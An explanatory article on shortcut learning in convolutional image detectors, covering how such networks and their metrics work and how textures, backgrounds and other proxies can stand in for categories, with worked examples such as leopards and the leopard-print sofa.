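# Shortcut learning in convolutional detectors: textures, colours and backgrounds as stand-ins for categories

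## What does a convolutional detector learn from, and what counts as a shortcut?

A convolutional detector is a neural network that takes in an image and reports whether a certain category, such as a leopard, a cyclist or a sign of pneumonia, is present in it. It learns its decision rule from images that people have collected and labelled. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. The category the labellers had in mind is the *intended category*. The network has only the images and the labels, and it often comes to depend on something that accompanies the category in those images, such as a spotted texture, the grass under the cows or, in some medical cases, the mark of a particular hospital. This stand-in is called a *proxy*, and a decision rule that relies on one is a *shortcut*. A shortcut gives right answers while the proxy and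 the category appear together, but wrong ones when either appears without the other.

### From pixels to a score

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, with three numbers per pixel if the image is in colour. A *convolutional filter* is a much smaller grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For a grey image X and a filter W, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, write the result at position (i, j) as

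Y[i, j] = Σ X[i+u, j+v] · W[u, v] + b

where the sum runs over all the cells (u, v) of the filter and b is a constant. For a colour image the sum also runs over the three colour channels, so a 3-by-3 filter has 27 weights.

A 3×3 filter with 1s in its top row, 0s in the middle row and −1s in the bottom row responds to horizontal edges. Over an evenly lit patch, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch with a bright top row (each pixel 9) and a dark bottom row (each pixel 1), the output is 27 − 3 = 24. The filter responds to these edges anywhere in the image because the same weights are applied at every position. A network learns such weights during training rather than having an engineer choose them.

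The outputs of one filter form a new grid called a *feature map* (or activation map), usually after the network has replaced negative values with zero. A layer has many filters, so it produces many maps, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. Each later filter therefore draws on a larger piece of the original image. Gammelli and colleagues note that filters look much like edge detectors in early layers and more like actual objects in late ones.

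The last part of the network is the *classification head*, which turns the final feature maps into one score per category. In older designs, it consists of fully connected layers, which give every position in each map its own weight. Many newer networks average each map over the whole image, then weight the averages, which discards most of the information about where a feature was. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

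A network is trained to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong it is. For classification, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives about 0.7, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss across the *positive examples* (images with the label "leopard", say) and *negative examples* (images without it). The loss depends only on the probability and the label, so two networks that give a cow image a 0.99 probability of being "cow" have the same loss, even if one relies on the horns and the other on the pasture.

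### Adding boxes

A *box detector* locates and names objects. For each object, it outputs a rectangle (four numbers), a category, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The first successful convolutional design, R-CNN in 2014, used a separate program to pick about 2,000 candidate regions per image and then ran the network on each one, which could take minutes. Fast R-CNN, its successor, ran the network once over the whole image and cut the candidate regions out of the resulting feature map. This was much faster, and it also meant that the features inside a region could carry information from pixels outside it, because each point on a late feature map depends on a wide area of the image.

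*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) let the network propose its own regions. It placed nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every position on the feature map, in three sizes and three proportions. A typical map had about 2,400 positions, so there were about 21,600 anchors in all. A small sub-network scored each anchor for whether it contained an object and predicted four corrections to make the box fit better. The sub-network used only a 3-by-3 window of the map, but that window drew on a region of the input image 171 or 228 pixels across in the two networks tested.

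Whether an anchor counts as positive depends on how much it overlaps a hand-drawn box. The overlap is measured by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels have an IoU of 0.82 if one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, and 0.67 if it is shifted by 20. Ren and colleagues labelled an anchor positive if its IoU with some hand-drawn box exceeded 0.7, or if no other anchor overlapped that box better. They labelled it negative if its IoU was below 0.3 with every hand-drawn box, and left the anchors in between out of training. Since negatives vastly outnumber positives, they sampled 256 anchors per image, at most half of them positive, and used more negatives when there were too few positives.

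The loss penalises wrong classifications and, for positives only, badly placed boxes. The network therefore learns from a patch of road or sky only that no object is there. A second stage then sorts the surviving proposals into categories, one of which is "background".

Later detectors changed much of this design. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict categories and boxes at every position. Anchor-free detectors drop the reference boxes. Detectors built on transformers, networks that relate all parts of an image to one another, predict the whole set of objects at once. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent member of the YOLO family, the one-stage convolutional line that they call the most widely deployed in industry. Most convolutional detectors report the same object several times and need a clean-up step to delete the duplicates, whereas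 YOLO26 trains an output branch that gives one box per object. YOLO26 also changes how positives are chosen. The earlier YOLO procedure took them from grid points inside the hand-drawn box, so a very small object could fall between the grid points, get no positives and contribute nothing to training. All these detectors still learn from the same kind of training signal, in which some regions count as positive, others count as negative, and the loss compares the network's output with the labels.

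### Precision, recall and average precision

A box detector produces far more boxes than the user needs, most of them with low confidence, so the user sets a *confidence threshold* and discards every box below it. *Precision* is the share of the remaining boxes that are correct, so false detections lower it. *Recall* is the share of the real objects that the detector found, so it falls when objects are missed. As *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains, lowering the threshold tends to raise recall but reduce precision. Neither measure includes correct rejections, which would be hard to count because an image contains a practically unlimited number of empty boxes.

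*Average precision* (AP) sums up this trade-off in one number. The procedure in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) starts by matching each detection to the real object that it overlaps most, if the overlap is large enough (an IoU above 0.5 in the PASCAL VOC benchmark). The most confident detection of each object counts as correct, and any further detection of the same object counts as false. Then one goes down the list in order of confidence and computes precision and recall after each entry. Suppose a test set contains four leopards and a detector returns five boxes:

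| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after replacing the precision at each point with the best precision found at that recall or higher. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0, because the detector never finds the fourth leopard. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The older PASCAL VOC method, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out step by step, uses only eleven recall levels and gives 0.68 for the same detections. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines *mean average precision* (mAP) as the mean of AP over all categories,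 though many researchers also call it AP.

The most common benchmark is COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 categories of everyday object. COCO averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so it also rewards tight boxes. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. On this scale, the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5, depending on their size, and the largest model in *GTR* (2026) reaches 59.4. Small differences between such scores deserve caution. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) points out that AP depends on details of matching and interpolation, so two scores are comparable only if the images and settings were the same. A high AP is evidence that a detector's output agrees with the labels on those images, but it doesn't show which features produced the agreement.

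### Four nested sets of rules

The standard account of what counts as a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a trained network as a decision rule that assigns a category to every possible image, and they sort all such rules by the tests each one passes.

Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling the collected images and holding some back. The held-out images come from the same source as the training images and were collected in the same way, so testing on them is called an *i.i.d. test* (for "independent and identically distributed"). An *o.o.d. test* (for "out of distribution") uses images that differ systematically from the training images, for example by showing objects in new places or at new sizes.

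Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a toy problem. They trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the locations, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned which corners belong to which label.

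The largest of their sets contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel anywhere", which fails because moons have white pixels too. Inside it lies the set of rules that fit the training images. A smaller set within that one contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test, and the toy problem has at least three of these. One can go by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost set holds the intended rule, here shape, which keeps working when the objects move or change size. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test and lie outside the innermost set. With a memorising rule added as an example of overfitting, the toy problem looks like this:

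| Rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training image | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by the corner | passes | passes | fails when objects move |
| Go by the shape | passes | passes | passes |

An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. Varying the size of the objects, for example, exposes a detector that counts pixels but not one that uses the corner rule. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good o.o.d. test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer (which rules out white noise), and be hard enough that most current models struggle. The difficulty requirement makes the test more useful as a benchmark, but a test that a detector handles easily can still be o.o.d.

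The scheme also simplifies practice. In it, a rule either passes or fails a test, but a real box detector might score 57 on familiar images and 40 on unfamiliar ones, and may rely on both the animal and the grass. Researchers therefore mostly measure how far a score falls. A fall alone doesn't prove that the detector uses a shortcut, because the new images may be harder, with smaller or blurrier objects. The toy problem avoids this difficulty, since moving a star to another corner makes it no harder to recognise.

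### Could a convolutional network have taken this shortcut?

In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, by design, could not have learned the corner rule. A fully connected layer has separate weights for the top left and the top right of the image, so it can treat the same shape differently in each. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, and if the network then takes the average or the maximum over the whole feature map, information about the shape's location should be lost.

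*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed, however, that convolutional networks can recover location from the edges of the image. A filter that reaches the edge runs out of pixels, so networks commonly either stop it short of the edge or pad the image with zeros. Both methods make the network treat pixels near the border differently from those in the middle. A network with a single convolutional layer and a maximum over the whole map learned to tell perfectly whether an identical patch lay in the top left or the bottom right. In deeper networks the effect spreads inwards. A ResNet-18, a medium-sized standard network, could still tell the two locations apart at 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than the 112 pixels between the border and the centre of a standard 224-pixel image.

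They also tested whether a network would use location when the task did not require it. The images showed a red and a green block side by side, and the label depended only on which was on the left. In training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. The test swapped these positions. Accuracy fell from 100.0% to 0.2% for a network without padding, and from 99.8% to 8.4% for one with ordinary zero padding. With enough extra padding for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, accuracy was 89.7% both before and after the swap. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) supports the same explanation, finding that zeros gave networks the most information about position among the common types of padding.

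Neither experiment used stars and moons, so a convolutional network might still learn to use shape in that case. But the general claim that the design rules out shortcuts through location does not hold for networks with ordinary padding. Elsewhere in the same preprint, Geirhos and colleagues make the milder claim that convolutions make it harder to use location. The taxonomy section of the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (November 2020) omits the footnote.

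### Other ways of being wrong, and other names

Overfitting is the failure people most often confuse with a shortcut. An overfitted network has learned details peculiar to individual training images, so it does worse on held-out images from the same source, and the usual test on those images reveals the problem. A network that relies on a shortcut passes this test. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the held-out images often contain the same accidental pairing of feature and category as the training images, so the score stays high throughout development and overstates how well the network will do elsewhere.

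Shortcut errors also differ from random errors. Every detector makes some scattered mistakes, for instance on blurred or ambiguous images, that no single feature predicts, whereas a shortcut's mistakes follow the proxy. In the red-and-green test, the network scored 0.2%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. This is as expected if the network relied on location, because the locations had been swapped. An accuracy near chance can also result from a shortcut. If stars and moons appear equally often in all four corners, the corner rule gets half of them right, but anyone who knows the rule can predict which images it will get wrong.

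Label noise means that some labels are wrong, such as a moon marked as a star. A shortcut can arise even when every label is correct, as it did in the star-and-moon data, where careful relabelling would have changed nothing.

The literature uses several other names for shortcuts or closely related things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) tries to organise these terms. It first separates the input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended from those that are not. A *spurious correlation* is a correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature. It is a property of the data, and a shortcut appears when a model relies on it. A dataset can therefore be full of spurious correlations that a given network ignores. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, as it was between the corner and the label in the toy problem.

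This definition classifies a network by what it relies on, whereas the four nested sets classify it by which tests it passes. The two can give different results. If a proxy and its category always occur together in the tests people run, a network that relies on the proxy has a shortcut in the Darmstadt sense even though nobody has seen it fail.

The Darmstadt team treat the *Clever Hans effect* as the same thing as a shortcut. The name comes from a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces, and failed when he could not see them. Psychologists know many similar cases, including one recounted by Geirhos and colleagues in which rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The term *confounder* fits less well. In causal analysis it means a common cause of two things, and the Darmstadt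 team advise against using it for the proxy itself.

They also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations, using photographs of birds as an example. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so the background predicts the type of bird in the world as well as in the dataset. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures also predicts the type, but only because of how someone collected the images. Whether the background is a proxy depends on what the labels are for. A detector that relies on the water has taken a shortcut if the labels are meant to record the kind of bird, but if they are meant to record the habitat, the water is the intended feature and the bird is the proxy. Most of the photographs could carry the same labels in either case.

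## Why can a finite set of examples not settle which category was meant?

The star-and-moon network could learn the corner rule because the corners predicted the labels in its training images as well as the shapes did. The same problem arises for any detector trained on examples. Suppose someone trains a leopard detector on correctly labelled images. Every positive example shows an ordinary leopard, with black spots on a tawny coat. The negative examples show roads, trees, people, furniture and a few grey cats, and none of them contains a spotted surface or combines tawny with black.

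Several rules fit these images perfectly. One accepts any spotted surface, another accepts anything spotted and cat-shaped, and a third accepts anything tawny and black. The intended rule, which accepts leopards and nothing else, fits too, but no better than the others. The examples do exclude some rules ("cat-shaped" alone fails on the grey cats), but telling the remaining ones apart takes an image on which they disagree:

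| Image | Leopard? | "Spotted surface" | "Spotted and cat-shaped" | "Tawny and black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leopard | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grey cat | no | no | no | no |
| Leopard-print sofa | no | yes | no | yes |
| Jaguar | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Black leopard | yes | no | no | no |
| Leopard with pale brown spots | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only a spotted thing that is not a leopard, or a leopard without spots, can count against "spotted surface", and the training set has neither. The colour rule has its own exceptions. *The ‘Sandalwood Leopard’* describes the real leopard in the last row, a female with pale brown rosettes that camera traps photographed in southern India. The black leopard is a less clear case than the table suggests. *How the Leopard Hides Its Spots* points out that its rosettes are still visible as a deeper black, so a sensitive enough spot filter might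 respond to them.

Three yes-or-no features (spotted, cat-shaped, tawny-and-black) make eight combinations, and the training images contain three of them. Each of the other five could get either label, so 2⁵ = 32 rules built from these features fit the data. Adding a leopard-print sofa as a negative example determines the label of one more combination and leaves 16 rules. A black leopard matches a grey cat on all three features, so the detector would need another feature, such as the proportions of the head and body, to tell them apart. With 20 yes-or-no features there are over a million combinations, and 10,000 images can determine the labels of at most 10,000 of them.

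The examples alone favour none of the 32 rules, yet training ends with one. Whatever leads training to one fitting rule rather than another is called its *inductive bias*. Geirhos and colleagues define this as all the assumptions a model incorporates, including the choice of architecture, and argue that data cannot replace such assumptions.

### The leopard-print sofa

The sofa comes from a blog post, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015). Khurshudov gave a picture of it to CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The network returned category 290, which is the jaguar in the class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* (the leopard is 288). The list also includes "studio couch, day bed", so a suitable label was available. Khurshudov reported that commercial services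 did no better, although he had turned the sofa by 90 degrees in at least one of those tests, which makes the task harder.

A single picture cannot show which feature decided the answer, but Khurshudov guesses that ImageNet contains too few leopard-print sofas to matter, so black spots almost always mean a big cat. The spots also help to tell the cats apart. A jaguar has large rosettes with a small black spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots. The jaguars and cheetahs in ImageNet therefore rule out "any spotted surface" as a rule for leopards, but they do not rule out "small rosettes", which also requires no head or legs.

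### The chance of meeting an exception

Let *e* be the share of relevant cases on which two rules disagree. The rules agree on a randomly drawn image with probability 1 − e, so they agree on all n independently drawn images with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1% and n = 200, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Getting it below 5% takes about 300 images.

Leopards provide some real values of e. For black leopards, da Silva, Kawanishi and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping black panthers*, collected 619 confirmed records from across the species' range, of which 67, or 10.8%, were black. Other colours are much rarer. *New record of strawberry leopard (Panthera pardus) in Selous Game Reserve, Tanzania* describes one strawberry-coloured female among 373 leopards. The chance that a sample contains no exception is then:

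| Share of exceptions | 20 images | 200 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8% (black leopards) | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 0.27% (one in 373) | 95% | 58% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row matters most because the way people collect images can make e zero, or close to it. In moist tropical forest, 59 of the 196 leopards that da Silva and colleagues recorded were black. None of the 126 in tropical savanna and grassland were black, nor were any of the 69 in desert and dry scrub. A photographer who works only on the savanna may never see an exception, however many pictures they take. (The true share there could still be above zero. If it were 2.4%, a sample of 126 would contain no black leopards about 5% of the time.) The kind of record also matters, since black leopards made up 11% of the camera-trap records but only 4% of the museum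 specimens.

The formula also assumes independent draws, but photographs often aren't independent. The Tanzanian survey produced 4,028 leopard images of 373 animals, about 11 per animal. At that rate, 200 images would show only about 19 leopards. If 1% of leopards are exceptions, the chance that the set contains no exceptions is then 83% rather than 13%.

Even when a training set contains exceptions, they may be too few to change what the network learns. If a rule is wrong on only one image in 200, a large network can still rely on it and memorise the exception. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how often a confounding feature went with the target label in training, then tested on images where the pairing was mostly reversed. On artificial images of handwritten digits, methods designed to discourage shortcuts brought no substantial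 gain over ordinary training until the pairing held in more than 85% of cases. At 95%, most of these methods improved the models' ranking of positives above negatives by roughly 5–10%. This suggests that 15% of exceptions was enough for ordinary training on that task. Results on chest X-rays varied more, so there is no reason to treat 15% as a general threshold.

### What a good held-out score guarantees

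A high score on held-out images does come with a mathematical guarantee. If m test images are independent draws from a distribution P, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

|accuracy on P − accuracy on the test images| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.014. A detector that scored 98% on the test therefore very probably has an accuracy between 96.6% and 99.4% on P. Standard generalisation bounds start from the training score instead and add a term for how many different rules the network could have learned, but they also describe accuracy on P.

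None of this helps to choose between "leopard" and "spotted surface". If two rules disagree on a share e of the images in P, their accuracies on P can differ by at most e. When e is zero, they have the same accuracy, and the guarantee holds for both. Images from a furniture shop full of leopard print form a different distribution, Q, on which the "spotted surface" rule could be wrong most of the time. Some bounds cover a second distribution, but they include a term for how far Q differs from P, and the training images alone give no information about that difference.

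### Same score, different behaviour

If the examples leave the rule open, two training runs on the same images might produce different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with about equally good held-out scores. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

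Their simplest example is a basic model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts, however precise, can determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Both pairs fit the early data, but infections peak at 23% of the population with the first pair and 40% with the second.

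For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger convolutional network that had already trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Then they ran *stress tests*: ImageNet pictures with strong artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies:

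| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out images | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Images with altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies scored nearly the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than ten times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its score on the damaged images. On ObjectNet, the average pair of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same categories. Some of that increase is expected, since models that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree.

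These results show that the training images did not fully determine how the copies behave. They don't show that one copy used textures and another used backgrounds, because the pixelation and contrast tests don't isolate particular proxies. The differences between copies are also small compared with the drop in accuracy they all share. Every ResNet-50 copy did badly on ObjectNet, with a spread of only 0.2 points. If each copy's rule were a random pick from those that fit the training images, some copies would probably do much better than others. Instead, nearly all of them seem to have learned similar rules, which suggests a strong inductive bias.

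D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. The copies performed alike on the four camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a new fifth type. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared the predicted probabilities with how often the disease was present. The two copies gave closely matching results on the familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new type. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that results in medical imaging vary enough between seeds that claiming one model beats another requires stronger evidence.

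D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best possible score requires the proxy. As an example of the latter, they cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out images. The leopard detector doesn't need a proxy, because a photograph of a leopard normally contains enough to identify it. The intended rule would be no less accurate on the training distribution, but the data give no reason to prefer it.

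### Categories with few examples

In many collections, a few categories have thousands of images and most have only a handful. The small categories should have more proxies, because a common feature is more likely to appear in every training image when there are few of them. If 90% of speedboat photographs show open sea, there is a 59% chance that five training images all show it, but only a 0.5% chance that fifty do.

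Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 equally large categories, and another on a version in which the categories range from common to rare. For each picture they computed a *class activation map*, which adds up the network's final feature maps, weighted by how much each contributes to a category's score, to show which parts of the image supported that category. They then compared the two networks' maps of the same picture. The maps were very similar for common categories but much less similar for rare ones. In an illustration from their paper, the map for a tench (a common category) covers the fish, while the map for a speedboat (a rare one) spreads over the water.

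We would expect this if scarcity encourages shortcuts, but the evidence is indirect. The comparison shows that the maps differ, but the balanced network's map, which serves as the reference, may itself be wrong. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the maps could also differ because a network confuses similar categories or because training is noisy. A more direct test would move the speedboats onto land and compare the loss of accuracy for common and rare categories.

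### Would more data settle it?

Whether a larger dataset would contain the exceptions depends on where the new images come from. More photographs from the same savanna leave e at zero, but photographs from a Malaysian rainforest would bring in black leopards.

But a new source of data can also bring a new proxy for the label. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. In 43% of the settings, adding a second hospital's data to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy across both hospitals, even though it made the training data more like the test data. If one hospital has many more cases of a disease than the other, anything that identifies the hospital helps to predict the label. Balancing the data only sometimes removed the problem.

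Very large collections do help on average. BiT, which had more training data than ResNet-50, scored twice as high on ObjectNet, although it was also a bigger network. *From What to How* (2025) examined several versions of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images from the web with their captions. These were transformers rather than convolutional networks. They resisted spurious correlations better than simple linear classifiers did, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. The analysis still found more than 220 failures, some due to spurious visual correlations and others to ambiguous words or writing in the image. Another test of CLIP uses photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the test was designed to expose biases that tests on ImageNet had missed.

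Khurshudov accepted that enough sofas in the training set would correct the error on the leopard-print sofa, but expected other anomalies to remain because people decorate so many things with patterns. Images chosen to distinguish between possible categories can help more than images gathered in bulk. Twenty pictures of leopard-print furniture, labelled as negatives, would count against "spotted surface", while a million more pictures of leopards on the savanna would not. But someone must first suspect that the detector relies on spots, and even with the furniture included, "spotted and cat-shaped" still fits every image.

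## Why does training favour the feature that is easiest to extract?

When several rules fit the training data, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias depends partly on two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature agrees with the label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Networks often rely on a more available feature rather than a more predictive one, even when this makes them less accurate.

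### Setting predictivity and availability separately

In most photographs, how well a feature predicts the label is hard to separate from how easy the feature is to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could set each property independently. Every example has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the proxy ("shortcut") and z_c for the intended ("core") feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ_s or yμ_c and a standard deviation of 1, so it tends to have the same sign as the label. The predictivity ρ of a feature is the probability that the signs match. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%.

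The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c are amplitudes. Raising α_s makes the proxy take up more of the input but adds no information about the label, and a classifier could cancel the change by giving the proxy a smaller weight. The ratio α_s/α_c therefore changes availability and leaves predictivity alone.

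To see which feature a trained network used, the researchers ran it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. With the network's answers ŷ coded as 0 or 1, and n combinations in all, they computed

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

A network that uses only the proxy has a reliance of +1, and one that uses only the intended feature has a reliance of −1. But the proxy carries some information about the label, so even an optimal classifier may use it a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance minus that of an optimal classifier, which they found with linear discriminant analysis. In most of their experiments, the intended feature had a predictivity of 90% and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the proxy's predictivity is 85%, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about 2.5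 times the weight of the proxy.

Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, it relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. With a large enough difference in amplitude, it relied more on the proxy even though the proxy was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the shortcut bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data, as did networks with a nonlinear step after each hidden layer, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Linear models, which can only compute weighted sums, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer with ReLU was enough to produce a clear bias.

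The researchers then encoded the two features in pictures of a circle and a square at random positions, with the colour of each shape giving the value of one feature. A feature's availability was now the area of its shape. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew, and when the circle had four times the area of the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

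A test with more natural pictures supports this. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 made many more errors on birds in mismatched surroundings, and the increase was far larger than an optimal classifier would show. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or removing the background's colour all reduced these errors. These changes did not alter how well the type of scene predicted the label, so the difference must come from availability.

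### One gradient step by hand

A small calculation with logistic regression, a simple classifier trained by gradient descent, shows how a feature's amplitude affects training. The classifier computes a score, w_s x_s + w_c x_c, from a proxy x_s and the intended feature x_c, and converts the score into a probability. Suppose the proxy is always +4 or −4 and matches the label's sign 85% of the time, while the intended feature is always +1 or −1 and matches it 95% of the time. Both weights start at zero.

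At the start, the model gives every example a probability of 0.5. Each example then pushes each weight by ½ · y · x, and the average pushes are

- proxy: ½ × 4 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 1.4
- intended feature: ½ × 1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.14 and 0.045. Each feature contributes its weight times its amplitude to the score, which is 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 for the proxy and 0.045 × 1 = 0.045 for the intended feature. The ratio is 16 × 0.7 to 1 × 0.9, or about 12 to 1. Amplitude is squared in this ratio because a larger input produces a larger gradient and the resulting weight then multiplies that larger input, while predictivity enters only once. The model now follows the proxy whenever the two features disagree, so it is right 85% of the time, although the intended feature alone would give 95%. The proxy would lead after one step even with an amplitude of 1.14.

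This describes only early training. If the two features make their errors independently, the weights with the lowest loss give the proxy a contribution of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, and the intended feature a contribution of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. These contributions do not depend on the features' amplitudes. With the same step size, the intended feature overtakes the proxy after roughly 80 steps, and accuracy rises to 95%. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are relatively unbiased once trained.

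Linear models do not always recover. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained linear models on data in which the intended feature predicted the label perfectly and a proxy with a larger amplitude predicted it imperfectly. The models still came to depend on the proxy. They used it to classify the examples on which it was right and memorised the rest, which reduced the training loss to about one billionth. Puli and colleagues trace this to *cross-entropy*, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm described earlier. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, further training with this loss moves it towards the solution with the largest *margin*, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. A feature with a large amplitude provides a large margin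 with a small weight. The linear models of Hermann and colleagues could not memorise exceptions because their inputs contained only the two features. They were also trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

### Why a nonlinear network might keep its preference

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why nonlinear networks are biased towards available features. When a network's hidden layer is extremely wide, each weight barely changes during training, and mathematicians can replace the network with a fixed function called the *neural tangent kernel*. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how strongly a training step on one affects the output for the other. Hermann and colleagues used it to work out which patterns a network can learn from their two-feature data. A linear network's kernel yields only a weighted sum of the features, while a ReLU network's kernel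 also yields a second pattern that is not a weighted sum.

They then calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a slight rescaling of each feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both, whatever their amplitudes a₁ and a₂. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. If the features are equally predictive, it is always more sensitive to the more available one. If a proxy has a predictivity of 85% and the intended feature has 90%, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the proxy once the proxy's amplitude is about 1.24 times as large.

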